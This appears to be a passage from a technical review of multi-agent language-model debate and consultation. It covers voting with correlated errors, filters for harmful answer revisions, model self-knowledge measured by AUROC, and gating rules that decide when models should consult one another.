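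The proof also treats every answer as a single vote, whatever the reasons behind it. But an agent that can check an argument, or learns a new fact from it, may adopt right answers more readily than wrong ones, and discussion can then raise accuracy. This is most likely when agents have seen different evidence.

To measure how much debate could improve if agents kept their correct answers, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop Qwen2.5-7B agents from changing them. This raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, well above the 76.9% for a vote without debate. A working system has no answer key, so they also tried two rules that favour the majority's answer. With these rules, accuracy was 75.2% and 75.8%, slightly below the vote without debate.

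### When advisers share errors

Voting helps most when the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If all three always fail on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and two of the models add nothing. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the majority can be right about 74% of the time.

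A majority vote can even be less accurate than each of the voters. Suppose exactly two of the three advisers are wrong on 45% of the questions, with each pair equally likely to be the two that are wrong, and all three are right on the rest. Each adviser is right on 70% of the questions, but the majority is right on only 55%. This could happen if many questions involve a common misconception.

Results from Choi and colleagues show how often copies of one model can make the same mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 78.7% of professional medicine questions correctly. If five attempts had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 93% of the time, but the actual vote was right only 79.4% of the time. In arithmetic, voting raised accuracy from 81.4% to 99.0%, probably because wrong calculations tend to give different answers, so the wrong votes are split.

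Different models may share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but their errors are unlikely to be fully independent because developers train them on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues found only a small benefit from mixing models in debates about web research. Six mixed teams averaged two points higher than teams of only the stronger model. In seven coordinated teams, mixing lowered the score by an average of 12.6 points.

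### Debate compared with irrelevant text

A debate gives agents a second chance to answer, a longer prompt and their peers' reasoning, any of which could change the result. *The Cost of Consensus*, published in May 2026, used two controls to separate these effects. Teams of ten copies of a small model answered each question over three rounds and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In one control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the other it saw only its own previous answer.

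| Test and model | One attempt | Debate | Unrelated text | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Hard knowledge, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
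| Hard knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Qwen teams that debated hard arithmetic problems did much better than a single attempt, but teams that never saw a peer's answer improved just as much, so the gain came from revising and voting. Revision without peers beat debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

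Ministral's arithmetic results help separate the harm of a long prompt from the harm of advice. Copies of Ministral scored 17 points lower when they read unrelated text than when they saw only their own answers, and a further 10.6 points lower when the text was about the actual problem. In the debates, the copies abandoned 70% of their right answers and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones.

In the knowledge debates, Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned only 12.9% of its right ones. But it started with more right answers than wrong ones, so at those rates it would gain about eight points and lose about seven.

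The controls don't show that a lone model with one attempt beats a debate, since every team in them had ten members and took a vote. The unrelated text may have helped a little, because it contained sensible reasoning about similar problems. The debaters saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, so they may have missed steps they needed to check an answer.

### Pairs that misunderstand each other

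The models in these debates could all see the whole question. When each model has only part of the information, it has to consult its partner, and misunderstandings can do as much damage as wrong answers. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Each model first worked alone with two maps that together showed the whole maze. It then worked with a copy of itself, with one map each, and the two had to agree on every move.

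Nearly all the models did worse in pairs, even though a pair had the same information as the lone model. The researchers think limits on conversation length are unlikely to explain the drop. In one failed attempt, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column while its partner read them as column and row. The coordinates of the start and the goal were the same in either order, so the partner had no early sign of the mistake.

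Mixed pairs did better when the stronger model spoke first. Each attempt's score was the share of the distance to the goal that the pair covered, with 1 for reaching it. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88, and two copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39. A mixed pair averaged 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 started, it set out a coordinate system and described its map in full, but when it went second, it tended to copy its partner's vague style.

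A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then finished the maze without it. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't simply have given them the route. The longer the weaker models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

Some pairs did worse than either model did with a copy of itself. When GPT-4.1 mini started and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was its partner, the pair averaged 0.28. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 0.36. Dividing up software work may also make models perform worse. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job.

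### Where teams do better

The largest gain in the study by Kim and colleagues was in financial research, where agents could look into separate parts of a question at the same time. In one example, one agent covered news and regulation, another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. Success rose from 35% to 63%, but separate agents with no coordinator reached 55%, so most of the gain came from using several agents and less than a third from coordinating them.

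In web research, communication made more of a difference. The table shows how the three newer models did on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | One agent | Separate agents | Debate | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 40% | 48% |

Debate beat both the single agent and the separate agents for all three models. Each score is based on 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2's three-point gain over a single agent could easily be chance, but the 14-point gains for the best Gemini teams are less likely to be.

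Giving copies of a model different roles may also help. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer. Single agents averaged 78.9% accuracy, a vote reached 82.4% and two rounds of debate reached 84.2%. But when copies with assigned roles answered school mathematics problems, voting reached 93.7% and two rounds of debate reached only 80.3%.

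*MoCo* (2026) compared a wide range of collaboration strategies, including discussion, on 25 datasets. Most strategies beat models working alone, in an average of 61.0% of model-dataset pairings, and the most effective did so by up to 25.8%.

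## After hearing advice, can a model tell whether it was misled?

Consultation would be much safer if a model could afterwards undo the harmful revisions to its answers and keep the beneficial ones. Hu argues that such a filter is hard to build. To recognise a harmful revision, a system has to work out whether the model's first answer was right, which is the same question the advice was meant to help settle.

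### The argument

On a question with one right answer, every change away from the right answer is harmful, and no change away from a wrong answer is. Hu writes this as

V = 1 − correct₀

where correct₀ is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. V is then 0 for a harmful revision and 1 for any other. It follows that, among revised answers, a score separates harmful revisions from the rest exactly as well as it separates right first answers from wrong ones.

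In the ice-cube example, the model's first answer was right, but the vote count favoured switching. Blocking the switch would have been justified only if the filter had a signal that the first answer was right, and a system with a reliable signal like that would have had little need to consult other models.

Hu concludes that self-knowledge limits every such filter, but the proposition also covers signals that don't come from the deciding model. Suppose a model that is right on 70% of two-option questions consults two advisers equally often, one 95% reliable and the other 30% reliable. Their errors are independent of the model's, and the model always switches when an adviser disagrees. About 11% of its switches to the first adviser's answer are harmful, compared with 84% of its switches to the second's. A filter that blocks only switches to the second adviser's answer has an AUROC of 0.85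 without using any signal from the model, but it relies on a difference in reliability that Hu's invented peers didn't have.

The equivalence also fails on tasks with several right answers. A model may replace one working program with another, in which case the first answer was right and the change did no harm.

### Changes from one wrong answer to another

Hu describes a revision with V = 1 as one that fixed a wrong answer. But with three or more options, a model can also replace one wrong answer with another, and that also counts as beneficial under the definition.

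Such changes are common. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and studied the questions on which the copies disagreed. They picked out 960 cases in which a copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. In 295 cases the copy went from right to wrong, in 349 from wrong to right, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. Hu's definition would count the last two groups, 665 changes in all, as beneficial, although nearly half of them left the answer wrong.

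The proposition still holds despite this, since it identifies the harmful revisions correctly. But the definition overstates how much a model gains by accepting the other revisions and how much it loses when a filter blocks them. Accepting all 960 changes would add 54 right answers, while a count based on Hu's definition would give 370.

Hao and colleagues also found that GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers on these questions when it reconsidered them without peers. Some of the harmful revisions that follow advice would therefore have happened without the advice.

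### How well the filters worked

Hu tested four small models on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Each model answered, read how many peers had chosen another option, without their reasons, and answered again. The table gives AUROCs for how well the available signals identified right first answers overall (self-knowledge) and separated harmful revisions from the rest (filtering).

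| Model | Self-knowledge on ARC | Filtering on ARC | Self-knowledge on TruthfulQA | Filtering on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, filtering did no better than self-knowledge. The exception, Gemma-2-9B on ARC, is based on only 35 revisions. The proposition doesn't guarantee this pattern, because it equates the two measures only among revised answers, where a model's self-knowledge can differ from its self-knowledge on all questions.

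Two other model families also scored between 0.64 and 0.89. Size helped little beyond 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 models scored 0.78 at 7 billion, 0.73 to 0.77 at 14 billion and 0.76 to 0.83 at 32 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 on ARC but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA. Models trained to reason at length scored between 0.64 and 0.73.

A filter based on confidence caught about 95% of harmful revisions, but only by blocking most of the others as well. Whether such a filter helps depends on the mix of revisions. In one set of 452 revisions by Qwen2.5-7B, 333 were harmful. Suppose the scores of harmful and other revisions follow two bell curves of equal width, as Hu assumes in a later simulation. A filter with an AUROC of 0.75 that blocks 95% of the harmful revisions would then let through 17 harmful revisions and 29 others, about a quarter of the non-harmful ones. If all 29 were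 corrections, the model would end up with 12 more right answers than if it had rejected every change. If nearly half of them replaced one wrong answer with another, as in the data from Hao and colleagues, there would be no gain.

The same AUROC is much more useful when harmful revisions and corrections are equally common. If the filter were set to make both kinds of error at the same rate, it would block 68 of every 100 harmful revisions and 32 of every 100 corrections. Over those 200 changes, the model would end up with 36 more right answers than if it had accepted or rejected them all.

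Other signals did no better. A classifier that Hu trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as the model's self-knowledge. Combining stated confidence with two measures from the output probabilities lowered the AUROC by 0.05 on average. Sampling the model's answer repeatedly gave at most 0.71, with no clear difference between 6 samples and 24. A classifier trained on the reasons that Qwen2.5-7B gave for its revisions scored 0.46, no better than guessing. It only used which words appeared, so a reader who followed the reasoning might do better.

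A model changing its answer is poor evidence that it should have done so. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) gave six models the statement "The answer is X" with no source. The models made harmful revisions 66.5% of the time when the statement was wrong and beneficial revisions 63.1% of the time when it was right. When they were asked the same question again without the statement, they made harmful revisions 10.3% of the time.

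### Steering the model from inside

Hu also tried to change the models' behaviour directly through activation steering. This method takes the average difference between a model's internal activations when it is right and when it is wrong, and adds a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model works. If steering made the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, harmful revisions would fall and beneficial ones would continue.

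At moderate steering strengths, the two rates moved together in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, staying within three percentage points of each other. A second way of finding the steering direction gave similar results in Llama. Steering changed how often a model revised its answers but had little effect on which answers it revised.

The strongest setting affected Qwen2.5-3B differently, cutting its harmful revision rate from 96% to about 33% and its beneficial rate from 98% to about 68%. Hu rejects this as a usable filter because it loses so many beneficial revisions. But if the beneficial revisions were all corrections, the setting would be a clear improvement under the break-even formula used earlier for unanimous peers. A model with 70% unaided accuracy would gain from a group that was right more than 53% of the time, down from 70% without the setting. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such advantage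 at the same nominal strength, and in Qwen2.5-32B harmful revisions rose by 21 points while beneficial ones fell by 14.

### Do newer models have better self-knowledge?

Hu's models are mostly small and date from 2024. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 newer and older models to state their confidence on up to 1,500 MMLU questions. AUROCs ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.77, GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B scored 0.80.

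Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.71 for version 4.1 to 0.80 for version 4.5, then levelled off. Opus 4.7 scored 0.79 even though accuracy kept rising. Cacioli looked at 80 questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly, and average confidence on the rest fell from 89% to 81%, which suggests better self-knowledge. Google's Gemma models improved more between generations, from 0.57 to 0.77, but mainly because the newer model stopped making most of the confident mistakes. It was almost as confident as before in the mistakes that remained.

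Results on other tasks are just as uneven. In a pilot with 108 medical questions per model, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.64 for GPT-5 nano, and 0.87 for the older GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.5 had no AUROC because it made no mistakes. For a model that accurate, every revision would be harmful, so the best filter would keep the first answer.

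ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score, on which lower is better. On 200 questions, some of them chosen to be unanswerable, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 0.103. A model that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Larger models generally beat smaller ones of the same generation, but the worst score, 0.367, belonged to the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

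Errors in self-assessment are larger on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it could settle. It gave itself an average 62% chance of success on the 87 that remained after an audit, but settled nine (10%). Its estimates still ranked the conjectures somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71, although with nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. The model made these forecasts before starting any work, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

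Training can improve self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) raised small Qwen models to an AUROC of about 0.75. The best recent models therefore do better than most that Hu tested, but on general knowledge they are still within the range Hu measured.

### Groups that start out wrong

A model's difficulty recognizing bad advice matters more when several models revise their answers in response to one another. Hu had groups of models revise their answers over three rounds, and compared groups that started mostly right with groups that started mostly wrong. On TruthfulQA, the groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer in 71% to 100% of cases, compared with at most 32% for those that started mostly wrong. On ARC, the figures were 94% to 100% and at most 36%.

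A simple model predicts where the outcome tips. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, μ the share of wrong agents that agree on the most popular wrong answer, and r the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. If agents follow the answer with the most confidence behind it, the two leading answers are level when p = μr(1 − p), which gives

p* = μr / (1 + μr)

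With the measured averages of μ = 0.61 and r = 0.95, the tipping point is 37%. It is below 50% because some wrong agents choose other wrong answers.

A simple vote on the first answers would turn wrong at about the same point, so this result doesn't show that discussion made the groups less accurate than voting. The discussion does harm by making a divided group confident, because a split vote would have warned a user that something was wrong.

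Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 didn't help. Groups of three different models scored 60% to 66% on TruthfulQA, while their best member scored 71% to 77% alone. When a minority started with the right answer, the others outvoted it at least 71% of the time, though each run had only 5 to 21 such questions. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o answers from four invented peers and found that its accuracy also depended on how many were right. Its accuracy was 6% when none was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

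Hu then simulated a filter's effect on the hardest groups, in which at least four agents start wrong for each one that starts right. The percentages of blocked revisions below follow from Hu's formula.

| Filter's AUROC | Harmful revisions blocked | Beneficial revisions blocked | Hardest groups that settle on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.64 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
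| 0.89 | 81% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.96 | 89% | 11% | 5% or less |

Hu concludes that preventing the collapse would require a filter with an AUROC of about 0.96, but a filter at the top of the measured range would prevent more than half of these failures. The simulation assumes that agents follow the majority, and Hu calls the underlying model illustrative. The 0.96 estimate applies to the worst groups after repeated rounds, so a single deciding model that consults once could benefit from a much weaker filter.

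### New information

The limit applies to signals the system already has, so the system can get past it by gathering new information. For example, if an adviser proposes a change to a program, the deciding model can run the same tests on both versions. The results are direct evidence about which version is right, regardless of how confident either model was.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add such evidence to the kind of vote-counting model that Choi and colleagues used to explain why debate often fails to beat voting. Each answer's score is its number of votes plus a weight for the evidence supporting it. Suppose two agents give the right answer and three give the same wrong one. Ignoring the agents' prior beliefs, the answers tie if the evidence for the right one is worth exactly one vote more than the evidence for the wrong one, and the right answer wins if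 the difference is larger. In controlled tests, Zhao and colleagues kept the proposed answers fixed and changed only the evidence, and found that correct evidence changed the models' decisions. Correct evidence can't help if no agent has proposed the right answer and the discussion doesn't produce it.

A model can use an adviser's argument as evidence if it can check the argument, but wrong answers can also come with persuasive reasons. Hao and colleagues found 487 cases in which GPT-4o kept its answer after seeing its peers' choices and adopted a peer's answer only after reading their reasoning. It went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases and from right to wrong in 166. When copies of GPT-4o shared their full reasoning, their majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, the same as when they reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens.

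Sources outside the group of models have a better record. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, but finds no convincing success with feedback from prompted models alone, except on tasks unusually suited to it. *Tool-MAD* (2026) let debating agents search for new evidence while checking factual claims. It outperformed an ordinary debate system by up to 35.5%, but its lead was at most 5.5% over a system that retrieved evidence once, before the debate. These are the largest gains, but they suggest that having outside evidence matters more than searching for it repeatedly.

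Retrieval helps only if the model finds the right passage and reads it correctly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models questions about financial documents. The models answered 83% to 89% correctly when they had only the relevant files, but 68% to 81% when the same relevant files were mixed with irrelevant ones. Sánchez recommends tracing every claim to the document that supports it, so that a reviewer can check the evidence without relying on the model's confidence.

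Developers can also change what the model sees before it revises. In Hu's tests, a unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a divided one. A system should therefore avoid presenting several copies of one model as independent votes. This doesn't make a real consensus less useful. Deliberately adding dissent could, because the models that Qu and colleagues tested accepted fewer corrections from divided peers.

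Hu also had Qwen2.5-7B state in advance what would justify changing its answer. About 37% of 76 harmful revisions broke the model's own condition, according to a judge from the same model family. Such violations could help a reviewer find suspicious changes, but only if beneficial revisions break the condition less often. Stating a condition didn't reduce the number of revisions, and a version of the prompt that drew attention to changing answers increased it.

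Mathematics offers the strictest outside check. Khaitan and colleagues had every claimed solution written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step of a proof. Neither the model's confidence nor agreement among its copies can make Lean accept an invalid step. However, Lean verifies only the statement it is given, and some of the proofs assumed geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain. Two more of the model's answers were valid for the questions as written, but only because the researchers had mistakenly left out conditions. In one, setting a constant to zero made the equation trivial. The researchers counted neither answer as a solution.

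## What can a system observe beforehand that shows whether to consult?

After a model reads advice, its self-knowledge limits how well it can tell harmful revisions from other revisions. A system can avoid part of this problem by deciding whether to consult before it reads any advice. A rule for this decision is called a gate, and it needs a signal that is available early. Some signals require almost no computation beyond the model's first answer, while others require several more calls.

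### Confidence in a single answer

The simplest signal is the model's own statement of how sure it is, which takes only a few extra tokens but suffers from overconfidence. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) found that wrong answers often came with high stated confidence, sometimes higher than that of right answers. Asking a model how hard a question is may be no better. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) used such ratings to detect errors on medical questions and reported AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

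A model assigns a probability to each token it writes. Reading these token probabilities requires no extra calls, but some providers don't reveal them. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) averages them over the whole response. An average can hide a single doubtful step. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the one that gives the answer has 0.4, the average is still 0.94.

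In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Yoa, Sim and colleagues look only at the tokens that state the answer. Their system treats the model as unsure if any of those tokens has a low probability, or if the model spread its probability over many alternatives. This can miss an earlier mistake, because a model that has written down a wrong calculation may be almost certain of the answer that follows from it.

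### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling several answers from one model shows how consistently it reaches the same conclusion. In the medical study, agreement among five samples detected errors with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. The samples need to include reasoning. When a model gave only the letter of its answer, agreement among three runs had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.54, because nearly identical runs tend to repeat the same mistake.

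Disagreement among samples is a sign of error, but not necessarily one that other models can correct. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared a vote among three samples with a debate between two agents. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions that require combining facts from several passages.

| Three samples | Questions | Vote right | Debate right | Errors debate corrected | Right answers debate spoiled |
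|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

Debate corrected about a quarter of the vote's errors in every row. When all three samples differed, it corrected more answers than it spoiled, mainly because the vote had only about 12 right answers that debate could spoil. Two thirds of the corrections came on questions where at least two samples agreed, so a gate that allows debate only when all three differ would miss them. Ministral 3 8B showed the same pattern more weakly, with 14 answers corrected and 9 spoiled when all three samples differed.

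A rule that started a debate only when all three samples differed beat the better of the two methods by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but these gains could be due to chance. Choosing the right method for every question would have gained 12.3 and 9.0 points. Classifiers trained on disagreement and the lengths of the question and passages did no better, although 300 questions are too few to rule out a better classifier.

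### Three medical specialists and a report

A system can also ask several advisers to answer separately, then compare their answers before the advisers see one another's. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this signal persists after the advisers consult one another. They ran three open models on 1,272 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 from a Vietnamese medical question set.

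Each consultation took nine calls to a model. The first call named three relevant specialist roles, and the next three answered the question in those roles without seeing one another's work. A fifth call summarised the three analyses in a short report. In three more calls, each specialist read the report and kept or changed its answer, and a final call chose the system's answer. The researchers recorded the specialists' votes before and after they read the report, and compared the system with a vote among five independent samples from the same model.

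| Questions and model | Five samples right | Consultation right | Unanimous votes, before → after | AUROC of agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Qwen3-32B | 86.3% | 83.3% | 81% → 97% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| US, Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7% | 90.7% | 90% → 96% | 0.68 → 0.57 |
| US, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 67.1% | 56% → 84% | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Vietnamese, Qwen3-32B | 71.9% | 71.1% | 72% → 95% | 0.65 → 0.54 |
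| Vietnamese, Llama-3.3-70B | 69.3% | 69.4% | 79% → 91% | 0.63 → 0.55 |
| Vietnamese, Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7% | 49.1% | 41% → 65% | 0.62 → 0.56 |

If a right and a wrong answer have equal agreement, the pair counts as half in the AUROC. In every row, consultation made the specialists agree more often but made their agreement less predictive of whether they were right.

Five independent samples beat consultation on the US questions, although the one-point gap for Llama-3.3-70B could be chance. On the Vietnamese questions, the differences were too small to favour either method. Consultation used 1.4 to 2.1 times as many tokens. The researchers drew the five samples with more randomness than the other calls, which may partly explain why some signals worked better than others.

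Losing this signal would matter to a clinic that lets the system answer 80% of questions and sends the rest to a doctor. With Qwen3-32B on the US questions, 16.7% of the system's answers were wrong. Keeping the 80% of answers with the most agreement before consultation would lower the error rate to 10.2%, compared with 15.5% if the clinic chose by agreement after consultation.

### How shared reading destroys the signal

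When two specialists agreed on a wrong answer and the third had the right one, the third switched to the majority's answer in 59% to 72% of cases. Dissenters who were wrong switched only slightly more often, in 63% to 78% of cases.

A simplified example shows why this makes agreement uninformative. Suppose three advisers answer 100 two-option questions. They agree on 80 and are right on 72 of those. They split two to one on the other 20, and the majority is right on 10. Agreement then has an AUROC of 0.72.

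All three then read the same report, and 80% of the dissenters join the majority whether or not it is right. The advisers now agree on 96 questions. The majority's accuracy is still 82%, but the AUROC has fallen to 0.54 because 16 doubtful questions now look the same as the 80 on which everyone agreed from the start. If only the dissenters who were wrong had switched, the AUROC would have risen to 0.78, because agreement would have grown only where the majority was right.

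Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their recorded votes. The AUROC was 0.54 to 0.57 when right and wrong dissenters switched equally often and 0.61 to 0.68 when only wrong dissenters switched, even though the final level of agreement was about the same.

The real votes show the same mixture. When the specialists were unanimous after consultation on the US questions, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time if they had also agreed beforehand, and 58% to 63% of the time if they had started with a two-to-one split. A system that records only the final votes can't tell these two groups apart.

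In a test on the Vietnamese questions, the AUROC still fell from 0.63 to 0.55 when the specialists read one another's full analyses instead of the report. A team of three different models began with a better signal. Its members agreed on only 40% of questions but were right on 86% of those, while three copies of Qwen3-32B agreed on 72% and were right on 80% of those. After the different models read the report, they agreed on 79% of questions and were right on 74% of those.

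The study tested open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on two exams with four options per question, using one round of consultation. Results could differ with stronger models or longer discussions.

### Stopping when the first votes agree

Because the useful votes come first, a system can stop as soon as they agree. In the medical study, the system makes four calls first and the other five only if the specialists disagree. This reduced the average number of calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure for every model and language. Using agreement among the first votes to detect errors in these answers gave an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70.

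Stopping early worked so well partly because the later calls did little to improve accuracy. When the three analyses split two to one, the final answer's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below the first majority's to 1.6 points above it. At least one analysis had the right answer on 69% to 93% of these questions, but the others rarely switched to it after discussion.

A second gate drew five independent samples and consulted the specialists only when fewer than four agreed. It consulted on 5% to 29% of the US questions and was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than consulting on all of them. But it was clearly better than the five samples alone in only one of the six comparisons, by two points for Llama-3.1-8B on the Vietnamese questions. In the other five, the gate mostly prevented harm from unnecessary consultation.

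Comparing one answer from each of two models takes only two calls, so it can use less compute than sampling one model repeatedly. When Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the US questions once without written reasoning, checking whether they agreed detected errors with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70. This method fails when both models make the same mistake.

### Why low confidence is a poor trigger

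All these signals estimate whether the model is wrong, but the value of consultation, like that of deferral, also depends on whether the adviser is likely to be right on the same questions. Suppose the model switches to the adviser's answer in a fixed share s of their disagreements, whoever is right. The change in accuracy is then

s × (share of questions only the adviser gets right − share only the model gets right)

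The table applies this to four kinds of question, with 100 of each and s = 0.6.

| Kind of question | Model right | Adviser right | Only the adviser right | Only the model right | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unsure, adviser has the missing fact | 40 | 80 | 45 | 5 | +24 |
| Model unsure, adviser lacks the same fact | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Model sure but often mistaken, adviser knows better | 60 | 85 | 30 | 5 | +15 |
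| Model sure and usually right, adviser weaker | 95 | 80 | 3 | 18 | −9 |

A gate that consults when confidence is low will consult on the first two kinds of question. The calls on the second kind are wasted, and the gate skips the third kind, where consulting would have added 15 right answers. It also skips the fourth kind, where consulting causes a loss, so it can still do better than consulting on every question.

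Yoa and colleagues write this condition into their proof that selective consultation helps. Let u be the share of questions on which the model is unsure, ρ the chance that an adviser it consults on one of those questions has the right answer, and δ the amount by which seeing a right answer raises the model's chance of being right. (In the formula of Feng and colleagues, ρ and δ mean something else.) The gain in accuracy is then at least

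uρδ

If the model is unsure on 30% of questions, the adviser is right on half of those, and right advice raises the model's chance of answering correctly by 40 points, consulting raises accuracy by at least 6 points. The proof assumes that consulting never hurts when the adviser lacks the right answer. If wrong advice instead lowered the model's chance by 30 points, it would reduce accuracy by 4.5 points, leaving a net gain of only 1.5.

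The LASE system tries to limit the damage consulting can do by letting an unsure model consult one peer at a time. The first peer challenges the answer, the second offers support, and an expert may follow. LASE stops as soon as the model is no longer unsure, though the model's increased confidence doesn't prove that the advice was right. The process uses about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

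A gate can estimate ρ from an adviser's past answers to similar questions. Without such a record, it has to rely on features of the model's errors that make them easier to correct.

### Debate Only When Necessary

Eo and colleagues' system, DOWN, starts with one agent's answer and its average token probability. If the probability is above a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise two more agents answer, each of the three reads the others' answers and confidence scores and answers again, and then they vote. The system therefore makes one model call when it skips the debate and six when it doesn't. The table shows results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories.

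| Model | One attempt | Debate on every question | DOWN | Average calls with DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% | 1.28 |

DOWN matched or beat constant debate with less than a third of the calls. However, the gate can't explain all of the gains over a single attempt. Llama-3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls, so it debated only about three of the 756 questions, yet its score rose by the equivalent of 11 questions. Differences in prompts or scoring probably account for most of that rise.

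On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require unstated steps of reasoning, DOWN beat constant debate for three models and did worse for two. The test had only 229 questions, so a two-point difference is about five answers. In a separate analysis on StrategyQA, when Llama-3.3 70B changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the change was a correction 87% of the time under DOWN and 40% under constant debate. With a team of three different models, the figures were 53% for DOWN and 69% for constant debate. One model's low confidence may be a worse guide to whether to consult when its advisers have different strengths.

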